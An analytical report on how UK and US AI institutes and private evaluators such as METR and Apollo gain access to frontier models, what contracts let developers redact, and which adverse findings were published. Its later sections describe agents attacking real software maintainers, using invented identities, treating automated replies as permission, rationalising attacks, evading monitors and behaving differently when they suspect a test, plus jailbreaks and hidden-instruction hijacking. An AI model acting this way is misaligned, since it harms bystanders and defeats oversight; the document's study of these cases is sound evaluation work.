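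The rest of the evidence suggests that the institute did not lose access because of its findings. The White House request reportedly covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and the American official's explanation would apply to any foreign tester, whatever it had found. Relations between Anthropic and the institute also survived. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that on 23 October Anthropic and the institute published reviews of a July incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. Anthropic would hardly have joined the institute in publishing more unwelcome findings if it had been punishing the institute for earlier ones.

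The more likely explanation is that the American government asked the developers to end the institute's access. It had no part in the arrangements between the institute and the developers, and as far as anyone has reported it issued no legal order in September, so a request was apparently enough. The developers had little reason to refuse, since they had no enforceable obligation to the institute and the American government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market three months earlier.

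If offended developers were the only threat to its access, a cautious institute could protect itself by softening its reports, at the public's expense. That wouldn't have worked in September 2026, because the request took no account of how the institute had behaved. The institute might now conclude that it has less to gain from tact towards developers than it thought. It might also become more careful about offending Washington, for instance when it tests a model that the American government uses or favours. There is no sign so far that it has done either.

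### The law that didn't come

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a bill would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and make the institute independent of ministers. He expected to legislate within the following year. Ministers postponed the bill in 2025, at first reportedly to align with the Trump administration, and Keir Starmer's government ended in the summer of 2026 without introducing it.

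By then ministers had stopped promising the bill and were defending the arrangement it would have replaced. In February 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate "where necessary" and otherwise rely on existing regulators (Westminster Brief, 2026). Narayan gave the fullest defence later that month, in evidence in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

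Narayan argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to the internet than to a medicine. He said the law should therefore deal with particular harms when they arise, through the regulators who already handle privacy, discrimination or online safety. Those regulators mostly check compliance after a product is in use. Before release, the institute assesses models and helps developers reduce the risks. Narayan called this combination "an appropriate starting position".

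Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the committee, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system if someone found serious risks in it before deployment. His main example was a data protection law that sets conditions on automated decisions about people. That law covers how organisations use a system, and it gives nobody the power to stop the release of a model that is too good at hacking. Chakrabarti observed that Britain has no prior approval regime for AI like the one for medicines, and Narayan didn't dispute it.

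He held the same position in April. When asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, he answered that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute's role was to build an evidence base for government.

This view has some merit. Most uses of AI have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, and people who understand lending should oversee a bank's loan software. Voluntary access had also produced a great deal of testing without any law. But the view depends on the institute seeing models before release. The rest of the system acts afterwards, so if a developer withholds a model, no British public body examines it until people are already using it. In February, a developer withholding a model may have seemed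 unlikely.

Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September, after the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether he still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering additional statutory requirements. Ten days later, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation, a single AI regulator and heavier obligations for riskier systems. The committee noted in its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent the release of dangerous ones, and that the institute has no statutory power.

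### "Guardrails for growth"

Byrne's committee, by then the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opened a new inquiry on 13 October, the day after Narayan announced that the institute had kept its access. MPs first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. They then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, including about their work with the institute. The institute appeared last, alongside senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*).

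The developers told the MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. The committee also heard that each company sets its own threshold for what is unsafe and judges whether its own models meet it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. This promise is hard to check without access to the models.

The committee published its conclusions on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, and the second is the lack of statutory powers for access to models. The MPs praise the institute's work as invaluable and credit it to voluntary cooperation and the institute's ability to attract talent. They then set out three things that such cooperation doesn't guarantee:

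- access to new models before release;
- disclosure of incidents;
- action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own.

The September episode directly concerns the first of these gaps. The third would remain even if every developer handed over every model on time, because the institute can tell a company that its model is dangerous but can't make it delay the release. Other gaps on the list are closely related to the second. Developers don't have to produce safety evidence before release, and no independent body has to verify their safety claims. An official with a right to enter and test could still struggle to judge a model if the company had never written down why it considered the model safe.

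The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The institute would continue to supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules.

A British access power might have been of limited help in September. The committee itself points out that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could get around this by making access a condition of selling in Britain, and that might work well for a product like Opus 5.5, which a developer would be very reluctant to withhold from the British market. It would do little for a model like Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering that model to anyone in Britain and so had no British sales to lose. And if the US government turned its request into an export restriction, as it had done in June, a developer would have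 to break one country's law to obey the other's.

A statute would still make a difference in less extreme cases. If the White House informally asked a company not to share a model, the company could reply that British law required it to, and the White House would then have to issue a formal order or drop the request. British officials could also cite a published standard when a company failed to provide a model.

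The government doesn't appear to have replied formally to the committee by early December. On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees. He warned that AI was at a tipping point and promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, which he called the "Manchester compact" (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). One of its four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.

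For the time being he continued to rely on the companies' voluntary cooperation. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked them to be transparent and offered the institute's help with independent evaluation of their models.

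## Private evaluators who work under contract with developers

A private evaluator has only its contract with the developer and any reputation it has built to protect its access, whereas a minister could lobby Washington for the British institute when its access was at risk. The developer helps write the contract, which governs what the evaluator may see and publish.

METR, a non-profit, is a useful example because it discloses many of the terms it works under. OpenAI says outside groups have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. Testers typically queried a model from outside the developer's offices, but in 2026 METR began sending people into them.

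### Three weeks at Anthropic

The first visit was in March 2026, when David Rein of METR tested Anthropic's agent monitoring at an Anthropic employee's suggestion. According to METR (2026), Anthropic provided "substantial access" to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered questions throughout. Rein found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic soon fixed some of them. METR judged that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

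Rein covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and one person can't test much in three weeks. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's public account as an example of a review with sensitive details redacted. It isn't clear how far Anthropic's right to remove text extended.

METR also reviews Anthropic's written safety arguments. It received Anthropic's sabotage risk report in full, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses what Anthropic removed from the public version. This gives readers METR's opinion on passages they can't see.

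Another of these reviews, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its February 2026 claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. This is a criticism of the argument, and METR could still think the risk low. Because METR expected Anthropic to revise its report, METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one that took account of the expected changes. METR (2026) recommended the first to readers and explained the differences in an appendix. Readers can therefore check what METR thought before Anthropic responded.

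### One report on four developers

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together and asked how likely AI agents were to deliberately cause harm inside the company that built them. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models, with access to the models' written reasoning. Each company also answered a detailed questionnaire about its models' abilities, its internal use of AI and its monitoring.

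METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human knowing.

Each company received a private report first and could then decide which non-public evidence METR might disclose. METR said the companies had no editorial control over the public report, so a company could withhold non-public evidence for a conclusion but could not remove the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this as more editorial independence than METR had in earlier work of this kind. METR also framed the main conclusion as one about AI companies in general, which probably helped, since a developer can tolerate criticism more easily when it also applies to its competitors.

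### Two reviews at OpenAI in one summer

Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The researchers were due to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They could not query the model involved or look directly at OpenAI's infrastructure data. The three of them also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they acknowledged was significantly worse than a human researcher's.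 METR has since described what a fuller investigation would need, including the ability to search a model's training data for similar incidents (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

METR published its 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's researchers state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so in the text.

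The researchers had also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. OpenAI didn't need to threaten anyone for this to happen. The statement on the first page covers what OpenAI took out, but readers can't learn from any such statement what the researchers would have written without that worry.

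A second, lesser-known review overlapped with this one. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI to test its system for monitoring internal agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' company-issued devices never left the building. In return, the researchers got what they called "a deep level of access", including to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses that could have let agents act unobserved. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

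OpenAI received a 61-page report on this pilot, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that, unlike in some earlier reviews, the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

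The public learned much less from the review with deeper access to internal systems, although both reviews took place at the same company in the same weeks. Part of the explanation is surely innocent, because a list of ways around a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it. That justifies removing the technical details, but not stopping the evaluators from saying that something is missing.

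### The terms that decide whether bad news gets out

Editorial control matters most, since whoever has it can change a report's conclusions. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

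A fact-checking period gives the developer time to read a draft and point out mistakes. Outsiders sometimes misunderstand unfamiliar systems, and Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. In practice, it is hard to limit developers to factual corrections, and the August researchers also accepted comments on tone and emphasis. One remedy is to publish the review both before and after the developer's response, as METR did with Anthropic.

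Developers also have a fair case for a redaction right. Evaluators see trade secrets, and one of them might work for a competitor next year. Reviews also create legal exposure. Charnock and colleagues mention a federal court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Developers that volunteer for review take on risks that rivals can avoid by refusing.

Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. "Confidential information" could cover nearly everything an evaluator learns inside the company, whereas a right to block publication only of vulnerabilities that haven't been fixed yet would be narrow. A person with knowledge of past dealings also told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

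Requiring the evaluator to say whether redactions matter places very little burden on the developer, because the evaluator can write "OpenAI removed evidence that supports this conclusion" without revealing the evidence. Readers then know how far to trust the rest of the report.

An exit clause, which lets a developer withdraw from a review, can defeat the contract's other protections. Charnock and colleagues list it among the ways a developer could limit the risk to its reputation. If the clause only ends the evaluator's access, the evaluator can still publish what it has found so far. If it also blocks publication, the developer can read a damning draft and then withdraw to prevent its release. Outsiders cannot count the contracts with such a clause or how often developers have used one, since a blocked review may leave no public trace.

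In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A month earlier, OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from what researchers published about their review. Most of what the researchers had learned came from non-public material, so the terms allowed OpenAI to remove the findings themselves. The researchers said it didn't, but the public had to rely on the company's restraint. Amodei's rule would protect key findings without relying on that restraint, but it leaves open who decides which findings are "key" and whether a company may remove the supporting evidence.

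### The evaluators' own conditions

An evaluator that rejects bad terms may lose the work to one that accepts them. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, tries to address this by setting the same conditions for everyone. In 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum operating conditions of independent evaluations. One condition is that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

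The forum has since endorsed embedded assessments and added minimum conditions for them. These are probably the ones in a public letter that evaluators issued in September 2026 and that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter asks for three things:

- independent control of findings;
- broad access to developers;
- protection from retaliation.

A contract can provide the first two, but retaliation is harder to prevent because a developer can retaliate by not renewing the contract. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who co-wrote the Kalkar paper, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". The forum's conditions could still help if enough good evaluators insisted on them, since a developer that wants a credible review has few evaluators to choose from.

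### The promise of permanent access

The ongoing access that Amodei promised includes desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In mid-October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, it may claim the right to approve Faculty's reports. By early December there was no public sign that Faculty had started.

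OpenAI got further. The agreements it signed with four evaluators on 16 November cover what it called a first phase:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. A second and broader review of monitoring depends on agreeing its scope.
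- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It won't be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two also intend an eight-week follow-up in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will analyse training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

It is unclear whether all four had begun work by early December. The arrangements are pilots with a limited scope and fall short of the access Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Amodei had given such checks as the reason for having embedded evaluators.

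Of these evaluators, Apollo has published the most about its contract terms. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and name the questions it couldn't assess. These terms are better for the public than those of the summer's monitoring pilot.

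The limits on talking to staff are tighter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, and if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so, which is a good provision because it makes the refusal visible. But these rules give an employee no way to report a problem quietly.

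Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the research teams and can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.) Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

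Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were harsher, arguing that the November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. They had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI reportedly said it dismissed them over how they shared information with outside safety collaborators. As former employees in a dispute, they have their own grievances, and the dismissals may have been justified, but remaining staff may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything awkward.

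### When developers choose to invite a reviewer

Charnock and colleagues warn that one-off reviews may give an overly favorable picture, because developers are more willing to commission one when they expect to do well. Industry guidance leaves that choice to developers. In a report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote that developers may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

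METR's record in 2026 doesn't fit the simple version of this argument. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in after the worst publicity in its history, when nobody could have expected a favorable review. Anthropic asked METR to look for weaknesses in its monitoring by attacking it. It also gave METR the material it needed to conclude that a risk report was inadequate.

The argument may still hold. The Hugging Face break-in was already public, so an outside investigation added little embarrassment and may have restored some trust. A developer also has good reason to want harsh results if it can keep the worst of them private, so that it learns about 61 pages of problems while the public reads a summary. On this view, developers are less selective about which reviews they commission than about which ones they let evaluators publish in full.

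Developers can also choose what the evaluator examines. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment at OpenAI, but the November agreement covers a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreement is "less expansive". METR may well find something alarming in that run and publish it, but it will be able to report much less about the parts of the company that OpenAI didn't open to it.

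The available evidence doesn't show how often developers decline a review because they fear the result, since it comes only from reviews that took place. Studying several developers over the same period, as METR did for the Frontier Risk Report, reduces this problem a little, but a company that expects to look bad can still decline to take part. A fixed schedule would stop developers from choosing when they are reviewed. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments, and Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028.

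## Which adverse findings the two institutes have published

Many of the two government institutes' reports on Anthropic and OpenAI are mild, but the UK institute published two adverse ones in August and September 2026, despite depending on developers' consent. In the first, it disclosed that agents running on both companies' models had attacked real people and organisations during a test. In the second, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked simulated bystanders in almost a third of runs.

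How much a result embarrasses a developer depends partly on what the institute measured. A high score on a test of what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, may worry the public, but it also shows customers that the product is powerful. Developers find it harder to present a result as good news when testers got round a model's safeguards, or when the model did something harmful that nobody had asked for.

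### What the institutes say about publication

The UK institute said in February 2024 that it would publish selected portions of its results and hold back proprietary, sensitive and national security information. This leaves open how much say a developer has in the selection.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published that October, explains more of the institute's practice. The institute wants enough time to report its results to the developer before a model's release. It gives each company and each pre-release test a code name, and restricts information to staff who need it. It also drafts its report, including the headline claims it expects to make, before it receives a model. Planning these claims in advance could make an awkward result harder to leave out, but outsiders can't compare the plan with what the institute publishes.

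In the same post, the institute declined to certify models as safe because it considered the science too young to support confident assurances. This protects the public from developers that would like to advertise government approval. It also means the institute never has to declare a partner's model unsafe. Its reports describe what a model did under stated conditions, and readers have to decide whether that is acceptable.

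When the US centre signed its agreements of May 2026, its then director, Chris Fall, similarly described its work as "measurement science", according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The centre doesn't appear to have published any policy that commits it to releasing results or sets out what a developer may remove from them.

### The first reports

The UK institute published its first test results in May 2024. It had tested models that were already public and found that even basic "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, worked on them. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) summarises this finding without naming a model or a company. By then the institute had also tested one model before its release, but it gave no results from that test.

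The two institutes then published joint reports on two named models: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. They had tested both models before release but published the reports afterwards, about four weeks later for Sonnet and two weeks for o1. They reported that known jailbreaks got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases, and that o1 did somewhat better than earlier models on hacking challenges. The jailbreak finding was mildly embarrassing, though other companies' models had the same weakness.

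In September 2025 the developers themselves published some of the institutes' findings. OpenAI had given the US centre early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and the centre found two previously unknown security flaws in it. Testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick that takes over the agent through hidden instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

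The public account of this serious flaw in a product on sale is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes the work as a success for cooperation. The UK institute's short notice, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, refers readers to the OpenAI and Anthropic websites for the findings and mentions that both companies had supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A company normally announces a security flaw itself because it has to repair the flaw first, but it then also chooses the wording and the level of detail.

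That December the UK institute summed up two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", which works across many kinds of forbidden request, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The government's announcement, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, puts the first finding in a subordinate clause and praises the "huge strides" companies were making. It says protection varied across companies but doesn't name those with weaker protection.

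### Reports on Chinese models

Neither institute needs permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. Several leading Chinese developers release their models this way, so the reports on those models show how the institutes write when they don't risk offending a partner.

In September 2025 the US centre published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it was much harsher than anything the centre had written about an American developer. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The centre tested downloaded copies of the models, so these figures don't reflect any extra filters in DeepSeek's own service. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented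 the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

The two institutes worked together again in July 2026, on Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) after Moonshot had launched the model but before the planned release of its weights. They found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in hacking ability. This finding is commercially unwelcome for Moonshot, but it is reassuring to anyone worried about what people might do with the weights.

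The same month, the UK institute compared open-weight models with closed ones more broadly. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that the comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in spring 2026. It also noted that its simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

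The US centre has criticised Chinese models harshly in reports it published alone, while its known adverse findings about partners' models came out in joint reports or through the developer. A wish to keep partners happy could explain this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The centre can publish what it likes about a model it has downloaded, because it owes nobody confidentiality. The administration also instructed it, in the AI Action Plan, to evaluate Chinese models, and officials wanted to show that American AI was better. The difference in tone is therefore not a reliable measure of the centre's dependence on its partners.

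The UK institute doesn't follow this pattern. Its most damaging reports are all about its partners.

### Reports on hacking ability

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and the UK institute published its evaluation the same month. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute gave it ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The models it tested were still making progress as their token budgets grew, so larger budgets might have produced better results. The institute also described some things that Mythos Preview couldn't do.

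The institute published its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, shortly after the model's release. It tested the model on 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on the simulated networks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve one puzzle that might take a human expert 12 hours.

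The title of that article shows why a developer might not mind such a report. After OpenAI had spent a month hearing how powerful its rival's model was, a government body measured OpenAI's model as slightly ahead on expert tasks. But Digital Today reported that the institute's testers also defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards after about six hours. That finding is plainly adverse, because OpenAI relies on those safeguards to keep criminals from using the model's hacking ability.

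The institute's newest test result, from 1 December 2026, is a clearer case of a finding that alarms the public and agrees with the developer. The test used "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that the institute built over five months with the security firm SpecterOps and help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Nobody had planted a way in, so the models had to find one, given only the objective of recovering a stored form of an administrator's password.

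GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on AISI's hardened cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and infrastructure problems ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute's director had expected the network to withstand attack for at least several months.

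AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the institute ran the models with their safeguards disabled, so the results don't describe the public versions. The test network was smaller than a real company's and had no cloud services and no security team watching it. A router misconfiguration also gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. However, more money or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

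OpenAI had already classified both Astra models as "critical" for hacking under its own safety framework. Curs de Guvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* notes that the institute's result supports that classification. OpenAI responded that the public version, which it had released two weeks earlier, had stricter limits and required separate verification for its hacking functions. A developer can easily accept such a report. British companies had more reason to worry, because the National Cyber Security Centre told them to reassess their defences.

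### Nineteen actions against real targets

On 28 July 2026 the UK institute's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent in a hacking test had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program. The institute stopped the test within about an hour and made the incident public on 4 August.

AISI had run two simulated networks 122 times with seven models, and it searched the records of all the runs for similar behaviour. According to its *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

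The worst sequence was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that the target uses. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a program's maintainer, the volunteer in charge of its code, to approve a change. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was avoided only because someone was vigilant.

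The 17 to 2 ratio exaggerates the difference between the two models, because most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. Counting runs instead of actions gives a fairer comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its task in 1 of its 35 runs, and Mythos 5 in 9 of 43. That is still a large gap, but it comes from few events under unusual conditions.

The institute had created some of those conditions. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it hadn't told the agents what they were allowed to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it seem that the task had no legitimate solution. The institute had no system designed for monitoring the test as it ran. OpenAI also noted the missing instructions in its account of the incident, and the programmer Simon Willison thought the set-up made the agents' behaviour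 unsurprising. The institute answers that some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The report damaged Anthropic and, to a lesser degree, OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence of the institute's courage than it first appears. The institute had to notify the people its agents had contacted and GitHub, which hosts the program, so the story would probably have come out anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents of their own in the preceding weeks, and the institute was reporting its own failure as much as theirs.

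### The simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

The September report is better evidence, because nothing had leaked and nobody outside had been affected. The institute could have kept quiet.

After the July incident its researchers wanted to know whether other models would do the same. They built a test that could do no harm, which Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe. Each run worked as follows:

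1. The model received a hacking challenge with a list of the systems it was allowed to attack. The public internet wasn't on the list, but the model appeared to have access to it.
2. The model also received a summary of long, failed efforts to solve the challenge, as if it had made them itself.
3. A second AI model played the rest of the world. It invented the response to every command, so nothing reached a real system.
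4. The researchers recorded how far the model went towards attacking an outsider, from looking up a maintainer to trying to deliver malicious code.

The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced only some of the scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still struggling to create an account, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

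In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, Astra asked for permission first in 82% of runs, and each time it received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its written reasoning that no human had sent it. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks in these scenarios fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

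The 29.2% figure does not estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour and turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block it. They regarded "simulation awareness" as the main limitation. Astra frequently suspected its surroundings were fake and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead, so it might behave better if it believed its victims were real. The researchers still found the behaviour worrying because Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

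OpenAI had reported that, in its own tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The institute found the opposite in its test. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI's claim covers a wider range of situations. A reviewer afraid of its partner could easily have left the comparison with the older models out of the report.

The timing was more convenient for OpenAI. The institute tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI published results from an early version of the test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. The institute's report followed on 28 September, when customers had been using the model for more than three weeks. At least some of the delay has an innocent explanation. Astra had too easily identified the early version as a simulation, and the researchers spent time making it more realistic. Souly and colleagues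 don't say whether OpenAI read or commented on their report before publication.

### The follow-up on Mythos 5

In October the institute re-examined the July incident to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked a real person. During the test, the model had described the maintainer as a character planted by the test's designers. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that belief explained the attack.

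The researchers took the record of the incident up to the moment before the attack and added facts showing that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone, but it still attacked in the simulation. Even with 16 additions, it attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

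The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in a form of "motivated reasoning". The poor arguments they identified always supported the view that the maintainer was fake, which meant the model could continue its task. They acknowledged that this explanation is indirect, because they had no information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

They also ran the September test on eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, by far the highest rate. The rates for the two newer OpenAI models were slightly higher than in September, at 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for Anthropic's later models were much lower, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

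The institute reported falling percentages but did not conclude that Anthropic had fixed the problem. The later models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had only recognised the test. A reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic could have published the percentages without this caveat.

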